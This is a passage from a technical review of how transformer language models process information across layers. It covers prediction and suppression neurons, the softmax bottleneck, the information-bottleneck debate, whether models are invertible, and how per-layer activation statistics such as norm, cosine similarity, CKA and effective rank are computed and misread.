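With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the researchers could look at the whole distribution of these effects. They picked out neurons with high kurtosis, meaning that a few tokens get an extreme effect and the rest get very little. Neurons whose extreme values are mostly positive are called prediction neurons, which make a small set of tokens more likely, while those with mostly negative extremes are suppression neurons, which make a small set less likely. Suppression also raises the probabilities of the remaining tokens, because the softmax makes all the probabilities sum to 1. For example, lowering the logit of "London" increases the probability of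 "Paris" even if the logit of "Paris" stays the same.

Prediction neurons first appeared around the midpoint and were most common about 85% of the way through the model. Suppression neurons then outnumbered them in the last few layers. The KL divergence generally fell fastest as prediction neurons became more common. It kept falling after they declined, in some models even faster. Lad and colleagues conclude that the model assembles candidates and then removes the unlikely ones. In the best-performing Phi models, prediction neurons made up nearly 15% of a layer and suppression neurons 25%, several times the density in GPT-2 or Pythia.

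The matching depths are only a correlation, and attention heads also write to the residual stream in these layers. Lad and colleagues trained probes on the activations of 32 of these neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model's own predictions. Groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron. The information is evidently spread over many neurons, although a probe can't show that the model combines them the way the probe does.

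The labels can also be wrong in newer models such as Llama and Qwen. In their gated MLP blocks, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative, which reverses the neuron's effect on every token. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Its activations are negative in these cases, so it adds −w, and a method that uses only W_U w would probably classify it as suppressing "John". The counts for GPT-2 and Pythia are easier to trust because those models have no such gates.

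In all 16 models, the MLP blocks' outputs also got longer toward the end. Because the final normalisation removes the residual stream's length, an addition affects the prediction by changing the stream's direction, and a longer stream needs a larger addition to change direction by the same amount. The vectors of ordinary tokens also grow in the late layers, so larger MLP outputs don't necessarily affect the prediction more.

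### The softmax bottleneck

The unembedding also limits which predictions a model can express. Suppose the stream had only one dimension and the entries of W_U for "Paris", "London" and "the" were 1, 0 and −1. A positive final value would put "Paris" first and a negative one would put "the" first. No value could make "London" the most likely token, even if the layers had correctly identified London as the answer.

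The same limit applies, less drastically, to real models. Stack the final normalised vectors for N different contexts into a matrix H with N rows and *d* columns. The logits for all the contexts are H W_Uᵀ, and the rank of this matrix, the number of independent directions among its rows, can't exceed *d*. Turning logits into log-probabilities subtracts one constant from each row, which can add at most one to the rank:

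$$\mathrm{rank}(\log P) \le d + 1$$

In the largest GPT-2, the matrix of next-token log-probabilities across contexts has rank at most 1,601, though the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. If the matrix of true log-probabilities for English has a higher rank, the model can't reproduce it exactly.

This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues credit it to a 2017 paper by Zhilin Yang and colleagues. They also cite a 2026 result by Ronen Basri and David Jacobs that the limit doesn't constrain a reasonable number of the most likely tokens. If so, it matters little for what a model writes.

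A rank limit doesn't determine how much information the vector holds about the input, and the unembedding doesn't have to discard any of it. The largest GPT-2 computes 50,257 logits from 1,600 numbers, which gives 50,257 equations in 1,600 unknowns. Anyone with all the logits and the matrix W_U could solve for the normalised final vector, provided the columns of W_U are independent. In the three-token model they aren't, because the third column is all zeros, so whatever the third coordinate holds is lost. Real models may have directions that barely affect the logits, since the unembedding can concentrate in a small part of the stream. Otherwise, most of the information loss happens after the logits are computed, when the model picks a single token.

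### What survives in the top logits

How much the leading logits reveal is an empirical question, and Fedzechkina and colleagues measured it in three vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They used synthetic scenes containing three to ten objects and asked questions of the form "Is there a blue sphere in the image? Reply in one word". The answer needs one bit. They then trained linear probes to recover facts about the scene from the stream at the answer position, and from the highest logits there. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the results included:

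| What the probe had access to | Colour of the object in question | Size of that object | Average error in counting the other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Stream at the best layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Top 2 logits ("Yes" and "No") | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| Top 30 to 40 logits | 84% | 73% | 1.51 |
| Top 500 to 600 logits | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |

The two logits that decide the answer contain almost nothing about colour, but a few dozen logits contain nearly everything that a linear probe could find in the residual stream. Since many of the questions mentioned the colour, some of this information may come from the question rather than the image. But the probes also recovered properties that the question left out, though less accurately, and no question gave the number of other objects.

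Fedzechkina and colleagues overstate how well the top two logits predict the amount of noise added to an image. They describe it as predictable "with high accuracy", but the mean squared error was about 0.78 in all three models, compared with 1.00 for a baseline with no information and 0.01 for predictions from the residual stream. Adding noise often made the models switch from "Yes" to "No", so the top two logits lose most of the detail even about something that affects the answer.

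Many commercial services reveal only the top 20 logits for each token. With that restriction, colour accuracy for the same model dropped to at most 48%, still four times the baseline.

The last layer's stream is the more important comparison for the bottleneck claim. Probes usually worked best on an intermediate layer, but they typically did about as well on the last one. Details that a yes-or-no answer doesn't need are therefore still present at the end of these models, so the middle layers can't have removed them altogether.

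It is harder to tell whether those details are irrelevant to the *prediction*. Training rewards the whole distribution over next tokens, so the colour is useful to a model that gives "Blue" a small chance of being the first word of the reply. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has no single target for judging what is irrelevant. The experiment rules out compression so strong that only the answer to the question gets through, but a model could still discard details that are irrelevant to every likely next token.

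### Evidence that doesn't depend on the unembedding

The logit lens applies W_U to the residual stream at each layer, so some of its results are guaranteed. At the last layer, the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's output is zero by definition. Just before that it tends to be small, because each layer only adds to the stream and few additions remain. The divergence would therefore fall in the last layers even if the unembedding had no special influence on them, but the model's training determines where the fall begins and how steep it is.

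The neuron counts have a similar weakness, because a neuron that promotes "Paris" by way of later layers would not show up in W_U w. But the definition allows prediction neurons in any layer. If every layer wrote in the output format equally often, prediction neurons would be spread evenly over the network, so their concentration toward the end is evidence for the three-region view.

Some measurements don't use W_U. Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of the residual stream at different layers. Each matrix records how every pair of coordinates varies together across tokens. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, two dimensions with huge variance dominated the comparison from layer 4 onward. With those removed, the matrices became gradually less similar as the distance between layers grew. Across models, the covariance often changed sharply at the final layer. A translator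 trained for one layer usually worked almost as well on neighbouring layers, but worse on layers with a different covariance.

This drift could mean that the directions change meaning with depth, or that they keep their meaning and the model uses different ones at different depths. Shone and Dunlap favour a largely fixed format. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. If that holds generally, a poor logit lens readout from the middle layers more often means that the prediction isn't there yet, at least after correcting for a constant shift like the translator's b. The drift is compatible with their finding, because the covariance depends on how much the model uses each direction as well as on what the direction means.

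Lad and colleagues compared layers using centred kernel alignment, which ignores rotations of the coordinates, and found blocks of neighbouring layers with similar vectors. A rotation alone could not produce these blocks. Their probes for word meaning became less accurate in the late layers, as expected if features useful for interpreting a word give way to features useful for predicting the next one. In most of the models, intervening on the last layer did far more damage than intervening on a middle one.

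These results show that the late layers are different, but not whether the output is the reason. Testing that requires changing what the model must output and checking whether the late layers change too. Voita and colleagues did this in 2019 by comparing training objectives. They found that information about the input token returned in the top layers when the model had to fill in masked words, but not when it had to predict the next token. Their estimates did not use an unembedding matrix, so this is better evidence than any logit lens curve that the output task shapes the last layers. However, the models were small, and the recovery covered only two layers.

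## What information-bottleneck theory says, and whether it fits a transformer

The recovery that Voita and colleagues found in the top layers was a rise in estimated mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For discrete variables X and Z it is

$$I(X;Z)=\sum_{x,z}p(x,z)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)} = H(Z)-H(Z\mid X)$$

Here H(Z) is the entropy of Z, roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify its value, and H(Z|X) is the entropy that remains once X is known. If X fully determines Z, H(Z|X) is zero and I(X;Z) equals H(Z).

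Suppose a model receives one of four equally likely prompts: "Paris is in", "PARIS is in", "Tokyo is in" or "TOKYO is in". The next word, Y, is "France" or "Japan". Identifying the prompt takes two bits, one for the city and one for whether its name is in all caps, but only the first bit helps predict Y.

The information bottleneck method, which Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced in 1999, looks for a representation Z that minimises

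$$I(X;Z)-\beta\,I(Z;Y)$$

The number β sets how many bits about the input one bit of prediction is worth. With β = 2, the options in the example score as follows:

| What Z keeps | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| City and capitals | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| City only | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 |
| Capitals only | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

Keeping only the city gives the lowest score for any β above 1. Below 1, keeping nothing scores lower. In real text, capital letters are also relevant, because "PARIS is in" makes "FRANCE" more likely.

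### What later layers can't get back

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the method to neural networks. In a simple network, each layer computes its output only from the layer before it. The layers then obey the data-processing inequality, under which processing can lose information about the input or the target but never add any:

$$I(X;Z_1)\ge I(X;Z_2)\ge\dots \qquad I(Y;X)\ge I(Y;Z_1)\ge I(Y;Z_2)\ge\dots$$

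If layer 5 has dropped the capitals, layer 6 can't restore them. But the data processing inequality also holds when no information is lost, as in a stack of layers that only rotate their input, so it is not evidence that networks compress.

Tishby and Zaslavsky argued separately that networks should compress their input. A network learns from a finite sample, so it can overestimate how much its representation reveals about Y. The worst-case bound on this error grows in proportion to the number of distinct values the representation can take, which is about 2 to the power I(X;Z), so each extra bit about the input doubles the bound. They concluded that "compression is thus necessary for generalization", meaning good performance on new data. But the bound doesn't establish that, because a network can do much better than its worst case. Tishby and Zaslavsky also saw no reason to believe that existing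 training methods would reach the optimum.

The inequality means that late layers can't recover information about the input that the middle layers discarded. Total information can therefore fall with depth and level off, but it can't rise again. Matrix entropy, a measure of how evenly token vectors spread over directions, falls and then recovers in some models, so it can't be a measure of total information about the input. Total information can rise again in a model that looks up token vectors again at deeper layers, as Engram does, because those layers receive a fresh copy of part of the input.

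### Fitting, then compressing

In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017), Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked these quantities during training. Their network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units and learned to label each of 4,096 binary patterns yes or no. Its units used tanh, a function that flattens out at −1 and 1. To calculate mutual information, they sorted each unit's activation into one of 30 equal bins.

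Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby found two phases of training. In a short "fitting" phase, the layers gained information about both the input and the label. In a much longer "compression" phase, the layers lost information about the input. The two researchers attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights from small random batches of data, and they credited the compression for the network's performance on new data.

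This is compression over training time, in which a given layer holds less information about the input late in training than it did earlier. The bottleneck claim about transformers concerns depth, with layer 16 holding less than layer 4 in the same trained model. Neither implies the other, because training could remove the same details from every layer, leaving no difference between them, and a network with a very narrow middle layer can lose information with depth before training begins.

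### The dispute over activation functions and bins

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reproduced the two phases and then replaced tanh with ReLU, a function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The compression phase disappeared from the ReLU layers, and their information about the input rose throughout training. The same difference between tanh and ReLU appeared in a larger network that classified handwritten digits, using a different estimator of the information.

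They explained the difference with a single hidden unit that multiplies its input by a weight w and applies tanh. When w is small, the activations stay near zero and occupy only a few bins. As w grows, they spread over more bins, so the estimated information rises. When w is very large, almost every input lands in the first or last bin, and the estimate falls to about 1 bit. But tanh never gives two different inputs the same output, so the unit loses no information. The loss comes from the binning, which is not part of the network. With ReLU, half the inputs give zero and the other half keep spreading out as w grows, so the estimate never falls.

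Without bins or added noise, the mutual information between a continuous input and a deterministic layer is generally infinite. Saxe and colleagues therefore argued that the measured curves mostly reflect the assumptions researchers make to get a finite number. They also found similar compression when they trained on all the data at once, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause it. Some networks generalised without compressing, and the reverse also occurred.

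One of their results supports part of the original idea. When only part of the input was relevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about the rest, even though their total information about the input, I(X;Z), could rise. This loss happened during fitting, not in a later phase.

*Information Bottleneck* (Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen, 2022) reports that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied during the public peer review that their critics did not know how to estimate mutual information, and presented a ReLU network that showed both phases. Saxe and colleagues tried two more estimators and still did not find the phases, but another group, using a new estimator, found them in the disputed network.

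Chelombiev and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, adjusted the estimate to each network's range of activations. They found some compression with three activation functions that do not flatten at both ends, though tanh networks compressed most. Some individual ReLU networks compressed, sometimes before fitting, but the average over 50 ReLU networks showed no distinct phases. These results count against the conclusion of a later tutorial, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), that flattening at both ends is what causes the compression phase.

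*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) reviewed 20 sets of experiments. Six showed compression, five did not, and nine had mixed results. Shwartz-Ziv co-authored one of the five that did not. Geiger argues that much of the measured compression is geometric, meaning that the vectors move closer together without merging. For example, suppose a network gives a different vector to each of 512 data points in four equally large classes. The true information is log₂ 512, or 9 bits. If each class gathers inside its own bin, the binned estimate is 2 bits. If all the vectors move into one bin, the estimate is zero, although all 512 are still different.

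Adding noise instead of using bins has much the same effect. Goldfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that mutual information in a noisy network roughly measures how many clusters of activations remain distinguishable through the noise. Their networks really do lose information, because the noise is part of the computation, but in an ordinary network the measured loss depends on the noise level the researcher chose.

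Lorenzen and colleagues avoided having to estimate mutual information by training networks whose activations could take only 256 values, which let them compute it exactly. The output layer always compressed. The last hidden layer compressed with tanh but not with ReLU, and no earlier hidden layer compressed with either. So the 2017 result was not just an artefact of binning, but Saxe and colleagues were right that it does not hold for all networks. Lorenzen and colleagues also found that networks with many units per layer lost no information even at this low precision. This finding is more relevant to transformers, whose residual-stream vectors have thousands of dimensions.

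### Why transformers are a harder case

A transformer's layers are deterministic, so the same prompt always produces the same vectors, apart from rounding differences between computers. If different prompts also always produce different vectors, the mutual information I(X;Z) between the prompt X and a layer's vectors Z equals the prompt's entropy H(X) at every layer. Any dip in a plot of I(X;Z) against depth must then come from binning the vectors, adding noise, restricting the decoder or defining X more narrowly.

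Residual connections also make it hard for a layer to merge two inputs. Write h and h′ for the streams at all positions under two different prompts. A layer F maps them to the same result only if

$$h+F(h)=h'+F(h') \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad F(h)-F(h')=h'-h$$

To make two different residual streams identical, a layer's additions to them would have to exactly cancel the existing difference, in every coordinate at every position. Fedzechkina and colleagues mention residual connections as one reason transformers may fail to compress. A layer can still cancel part of the difference and bring the two streams closer together.

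The data-processing inequality applies to the vectors at all positions taken together, but not to the vector at a single position, because attention brings in information from other positions. In "The capital of France is", the vector at "is" starts with no information about France and gains some. It can also lose information about "capital" and regain it in a later layer if the vector at "capital" has kept it. A drop in information at one position therefore doesn't mean that the layer as a whole has lost any.

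By the inequality, a layer as a whole can't hold more information about the next token than the layers before it. The logit lens still gives better predictions from later layers because the unembedding can more easily read the information at the position that makes the prediction.

### One token's identity, layer by layer

Voita and colleagues applied bottleneck theory to transformers by tracking one token's identity. Their models had six layers and used 512-dimensional vectors, which have too many dimensions to bin individually. So they collected the vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, grouped each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters, and used the cluster number as Z.

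They also trained a translation model and examined the part that processes the source sentence. Its information about the input token also fell with depth, but much less sharply than in the left-to-right model. That makes sense, because translating a word requires information about which word it is.

The recovery in the masked-word model doesn't break the data-processing inequality, since a single position can regain information from its neighbours. In a second experiment, Voita and colleagues replaced some input tokens with random ones and had the model predict the originals. Information about the random token fell with depth, while information about the original rose. The top layers therefore seem to predict which token belongs at that position, which looks like recovery when the input is intact.

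The clusters have the same weakness as bins. If "cat" and "dog" vectors fall in the same cluster, the estimate treats them as indistinguishable, even if an exact comparison could tell them apart. Voita and colleagues acknowledged that mutual information is hard to estimate in many dimensions, and checked their account with canonical correlation analysis, which measures how well linear maps can match one set of vectors to another. In the translation model, the change from one layer to the next shrank steadily with depth. It didn't shrink steadily in the other two models, which fits the idea that they first encode the context and then predict. The results held across several datasets and random starting weights, but they don't show that whole layers lose information.

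### Compression during the training of large models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) tested the two-phase claim on large language models in *Learning is Forgetting*. Their X is the text up to and including the current token, and their Y is the text after it. Y includes more than the next token because the losses at later positions also train the current vector. Most long passages occur only once, so they shortened both X and Y to between one and four tokens.

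Z stands for the model's vectors. To estimate its entropy, they rescaled every vector to length 1 and compared its direction with 100 random reference directions. A softmax turned the similarities into a probability for each reference direction, and averaging these over all tokens gave one distribution per layer. The information Z carries about X is the entropy of this distribution minus the average entropy of the distributions computed separately for each value of X. They then averaged these estimates over all layers, so their main results show changes over training, but not whether the middle layers compress more than the others.

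In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, measured on 10,000 samples of web text, information about the output rose first, and information about the input then fell as the prediction loss began to level off. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter model went through the first phase but then oscillated and drifted away from the supposed optimum. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia was still gaining information late in training, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to too little training data.

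They also compared 47 finished models. The ratio of output information to input information, which they call "optimality", correlated at 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks. The correlation was −0.38 for input information alone and close to zero for output information alone. The models differ in many other ways, so these correlations don't show that compression improves performance.

Conklin and colleagues write that training approaches "optimal compression", but their evidence is weaker than that:

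- They could not compute the true optimum for large vocabularies, so they used the line I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) instead. A vector that kept almost nothing could also lie on that line. On their scale from 0 to 1, the models' single-token input information was at most 0.15. For the largest vocabulary they could handle, the text contained 0.7 of predictive information on the same scale.
- The line is a strict limit only if X contains everything that Z depends on. A vector depends on all the preceding text, so it can hold predictive information that isn't in the last few tokens. A few of the four-token estimates do cross the line, although Conklin and colleagues attribute this to sparse data.
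- With three or four tokens of context, the models lost information about the output as well as the input. The theory predicts that networks will keep the former. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the two are hard to separate in language, because preceding and following text are so similar.

The estimate also uses only the directions of the vectors, and with 100 reference directions it can't exceed 6.6 bits per layer. When it falls, knowing the token is less helpful for predicting which way its vector points. Two vectors can still differ in ways the estimate doesn't measure.

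### Do two prompts ever produce the same vector?

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder-only transformers are injective with probability 1 over the random starting weights, meaning that any two different prompts within the model's context length give different final vectors at the last position. This holds before training and after any finite number of training steps. It is a stronger result than showing that the final vectors at all positions, taken together, differ.

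The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' final vectors as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and random weights have probability zero of landing in that set. Some weights do separate the prompts, for example by making the last position attend to the first token that differs, so the second case applies. There are finitely many prompts, so the result extends to all of them at once. A step of gradient descent can't map a region of weights with positive volume into a set of measure zero, so training doesn't make different prompts share a final vector.

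Some parts of a transformer merge inputs. Normalisation by length, for example, turns (1, 2) and (2, 4) into the same vector. But the model only receives vectors that come from token sequences, and almost no choice of weights gives two different sequences the same vector. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) similarly holds that language models are invertible for restricted inputs but not for arbitrary ones. It treats a model as invertible only if someone can find the inverse in practice.

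The theorem assumes smooth activation functions, exact arithmetic and plain gradient descent, but most large models are trained with the Adam optimiser, so Nikolaou and colleagues also tested real models. They compared the last-position vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions at any layer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through and 0.620 at the end. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that later layers separate prompts better, because the vectors also get longer.

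Exact arithmetic matters more than these tests suggest. A final vector in this Llama model has 4,096 entries, so at 32 bits each it can take at most 2^131,072 values. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the possible prompts outnumber those values once prompts exceed about 7,700 tokens, and the model accepts much longer ones. On a real computer, some prompts must therefore share a final vector, although most of them would be random strings that nobody would write. The same limit doesn't apply to the vectors at all positions together, since every added token brings another vector.

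Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model and one layer's vectors at every position. It tries candidates for the first token until the model reproduces the first vector, then keeps that token and moves on to the second. With the smallest GPT-2, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts tested, including some made of random tokens, in about 28 seconds each. With Llama 3.1 and Mistral-7B at 4-bit precision, it recovered all 50 of the ten-token prompts tested.

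At each step, the algorithm already has the earlier tokens and must identify only one more, which takes at most 17 bits in Llama 3.1. Its success shows that one layer's vectors together determine the prompt, but not that anyone could extract the prompt from the last vector alone. Nikolaou and colleagues write that their theorem guarantees such extraction only in principle, and leave an efficient method to future work.

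### Information that is there but hard to use

A layer can lose a lot of *usable* information even when the prompt can be recovered exactly. Suppose a layer stores the city from the earlier example as 1 for Paris and −1 for Tokyo, then adds 0.001 if the prompt is in capitals and subtracts 0.001 if it isn't. The four prompts give 1.001, 0.999, −0.999 and −1.001, which are all different, so Z still holds 2 bits and SIPIT would identify every prompt.

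Bins of width 0.1 centred on 1 and −1 distinguish only the city, so the estimate is 1 bit. Noise of around 0.01 would also hide the capitals. Even without noise, a probe that classifies by a single threshold can get capitals right for at most three of the four prompts. A later layer could subtract the city and multiply the remainder by 1,000, and such a probe would then make no mistakes. The usable information about capitals would fall and then recover with depth, while the mutual information between the layer and the capitals stayed at 1 bit throughout.

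V-information is the information that a restricted set of decoders can extract. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured something close to it in nine convolutional networks, which classify images by applying the same small filters at every location. For each layer, they fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct a patch of the layer's own input from its output. Their score is the share of the patch's variance that the decoder recovers.

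In seven of the nine networks, this share fell from almost 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one pixel. A shortage of output channels explained the drop better than depth did. A linear decoder recovered less of a layer's input when that input varied in many more directions than the output had channels. When the output had enough channels, the decoder recovered nearly everything at any depth.

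These figures don't apply directly to transformers. Spiridonov and colleagues tested each convolution separately, excluding anything a skip connection carries past it. The closest equivalent in a transformer would be a layer's addition F(h) without the stream h it is added to. The stream also keeps the same width at every depth, so it lacks the kind of narrowing that best predicted the losses.

The literal bottleneck claim is that middle layers discard information about the input. For transformers, this is false for whole layers in exact arithmetic. The middle layers could still make some details of the input too faint or too tangled for the rest of the model to use, which would be a weaker form of the claim. To test this weaker form, researchers would have to use the same decoder, or the same noise level relative to the length of the vectors, at every depth. They would also need to compare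 the trained model with one that has random weights, because some loss may come from the architecture. Spiridonov and colleagues made that comparison in their image networks and found that training made the input easier to recover in some and harder in others.

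## How per-layer activation statistics are computed and misread

Fitting a separate decoder to every layer is slow, and the result depends on the decoder. Many studies instead calculate one number per layer directly from the activations, such as the average length of the vectors or how evenly they spread over directions. Plots of these numbers are much of the evidence for and against the three-region view, but their shape can depend on choices unrelated to the model.

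### From a text to a curve

A researcher chooses some texts, runs the model on them and records the residual stream after every layer. For a text of T tokens, the vectors at one layer form a matrix X with T rows and *d* columns. Pythia-410M has 24 layers and a stream of 1,024 dimensions, so a 100-token text gives 25 matrices of 100 × 1,024, including one for the embedding. The researcher uses a formula to compute one number from each matrix, averages it over the texts and plots the average against relative depth, so that layer 12 of a 24-layer model lines up with layer 16 of a 32-layer one.

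In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) computed per-layer activation statistics for several model families, using Wikipedia passages of at least 30 tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used about 7,500 school maths problems.

### Vector length

The simplest statistic is the mean norm, the average length of the token vectors:

$$m^{\ell} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t^{\ell}\rVert$$

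Dividing a transformer into early, middle and late layers predicts little about the length of the residual stream vector, because normalisation removes that length before each block uses the vector as input. At most, the rate at which the length grows from layer to layer might change at the boundaries between the three regions.

Srivastava and Kanan (2026), in *LayerRoPE*, describe growth of several orders of magnitude between the embedding and the last layers. Some growth follows from the additive design:

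$$\lVert h+F\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 + \lVert F\rVert^2 + 2\,h\cdot F$$

If each addition F is perpendicular to the stream h, each one makes the stream longer. After 32 such additions, each as long as the embedding, the stream would be √33, or about 5.7, times its original length. Greater growth needs longer additions, or additions that point the same way as the stream. *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals*, a blog post from the AI safety company Conjecture, reports that in GPT-2 the weight matrices that write to the stream get larger with depth. The trend was much weaker in the two larger GPT-2 models than in the two smaller ones.

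An average over tokens can hide large differences between them. If a 100-token text has one vector of norm 10,000 and 99 of norm 10, the mean norm is about 110, which is far from the norm of any of the vectors. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tracked the first token separately. In most models its norm jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within the first few layers, while the average norm of the other tokens began to rise only at 40% to 60% of relative depth. In Gemma 7B, the vectors had large norms from the start, and the norms of the later tokens shrank and then grew again near the last layer.

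A large norm also doesn't show that a layer is important. In *When Shallow Wins*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found that the mean norm in Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed below 500 through layer 18 and then rose to about 1,200. They identified seven "key reasoning layers" by the size of the change in norm, all between layers 20 and 28. But adding noise to one layer at a time reduced accuracy most at layer 6. The noise test used only 50 problems, so it is weak evidence for layer 6 in particular.

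Some researchers treat norm growth as a defect that wastes the deeper layers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that the norm matters mainly for backpropagated gradients. Srivastava and Kanan tested whether growth is harmful by training models that scale down each block's input and scale up its output, by amounts that depend on depth. At 1.3 billion parameters, the variance of the stream was 4 to 100 times that of the model they modified, yet the new design reached the standard model's loss with an estimated 3.4 times less compute.

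The study also examined the learned weights that multiply each dimension after normalisation in 16 existing models. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the weights for about 99% of dimensions followed a shared trend, rising almost steadily with depth. Distinct early, middle and late regions would more likely produce steps.

### Similarity between neighbouring layers

Adjacent-layer cosine similarity measures how little a layer turns the stream:

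$$c^{\ell} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos\!\left(h_t^{\ell},\,h_t^{\ell+1}\right)$$

The three-region view predicts low values at both ends, where the format changes, and high values in between. But the statistic also depends on the length of the stream. A perpendicular addition of length 10 turns a stream of length 10 by 45°, for a similarity of 0.71, but turns a stream of length 100 by only 6°, for a similarity of 0.995. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) makes the same point about updates in general. So if the stream grows with depth, similarity will rise even if every layer adds the same amount.

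In *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, Shao, Wang and Fang (2026) used similarity curves to divide Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct into three stages. They call the stages conceptualisation, reasoning and textualisation. They recorded the vector at the last position for logic and maths questions in English and four other languages. For the same question in two languages, similarity rose in the early layers, stayed level through the middle and fell at the end. For different questions in one language, it fell and then rose.

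The first stage ends where the cross-language curve g changes the direction of its bend, which they detect from the sign of

$$\Delta^2 g^{k} = g^{k+1} - 2g^{k} + g^{k-1}$$

They used adjacent-layer similarity, which peaked at around 0.95 in the later middle layers, to mark the end of the middle stage. They labelled layers with similarity above 0.94 "idle" and started the last stage where similarity dropped back below that value. On some datasets, no layer of the Qwen model exceeded 0.94.

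The two same-layer curves are better evidence because they move in opposite directions. If every vector simply gained a large component common to all text, both curves would rise. The adjacent-layer peak is harder to interpret, because a layer with a similarity of 0.95 can still make a perpendicular addition about a third as long as the stream. Six such layers in a row would turn the stream by about 43° if their additions were all perpendicular to one another and to the original vector. Shao and colleagues also chose 0.94 because it lies just below the peak they had observed, so the peak isn't an independent test of the boundary.

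Their boundaries also differ from those in other studies. In the Llama model, the first stage covers two of 32 layers, or 6% of the depth, whereas Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues start the middle at about 20%. The idle layers begin at layer 20 for two datasets and at layer 22 for a third.

### Similarity of geometry

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two layers arrange the same tokens. Let X and Y hold the vectors at the two layers, after subtracting each column's average. Linear CKA is

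$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is 1 if one arrangement is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other. If a layer rotated every vector by a right angle, cosine similarity would be 0 and CKA would still be 1. The three-region view predicts three blocks of layers, each with high CKA inside the block and lower CKA to the others.

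CKA gives most weight to the tokens farthest from the average. If the same token has an enormous vector in both layers, it dominates all three matrix products and CKA is close to 1, even if the two layers arrange the remaining tokens very differently. A block of similar layers may then show only where that token stays large.

### How many directions the vectors use

The singular values of X, written σ_1, σ_2 and so on from largest to smallest, describe how the total squared length of the token vectors divides among perpendicular directions. Direction *j* holds the share

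$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

Four common statistics summarise these shares:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j, \qquad \text{effective rank} = e^{H}, \qquad \text{PR} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2}, \qquad \text{anisotropy} = p_1$$

H is the matrix entropy. Effective rank converts it into a count of directions, and the participation ratio (PR) is another such count. Anisotropy is the share of the largest direction, although some papers use the word for the average cosine similarity between tokens.

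If the squared length divides equally among four directions, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.386 nats, and the effective rank and participation ratio are both 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first contributes 0.25 to the entropy and the others 0.23 each, for a total of 0.94. The effective rank is then e^0.94, or 2.56, and the participation ratio is 1/(0.49 + 0.03), or 1.92.

| Shares | Matrix entropy | Effective rank | Participation ratio | Anisotropy |
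|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four of 0.25 | 1.386 | 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.94 | 2.56 | 1.92 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 and a thousand of 0.0005 | 4.15 | 63 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

The last row shows how far the two counts can diverge. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how similar language models' answers are, explains that entropy is more sensitive than the participation ratio to a long tail of small shares. The participation ratio squares the shares, so the tail contributes almost nothing to it.

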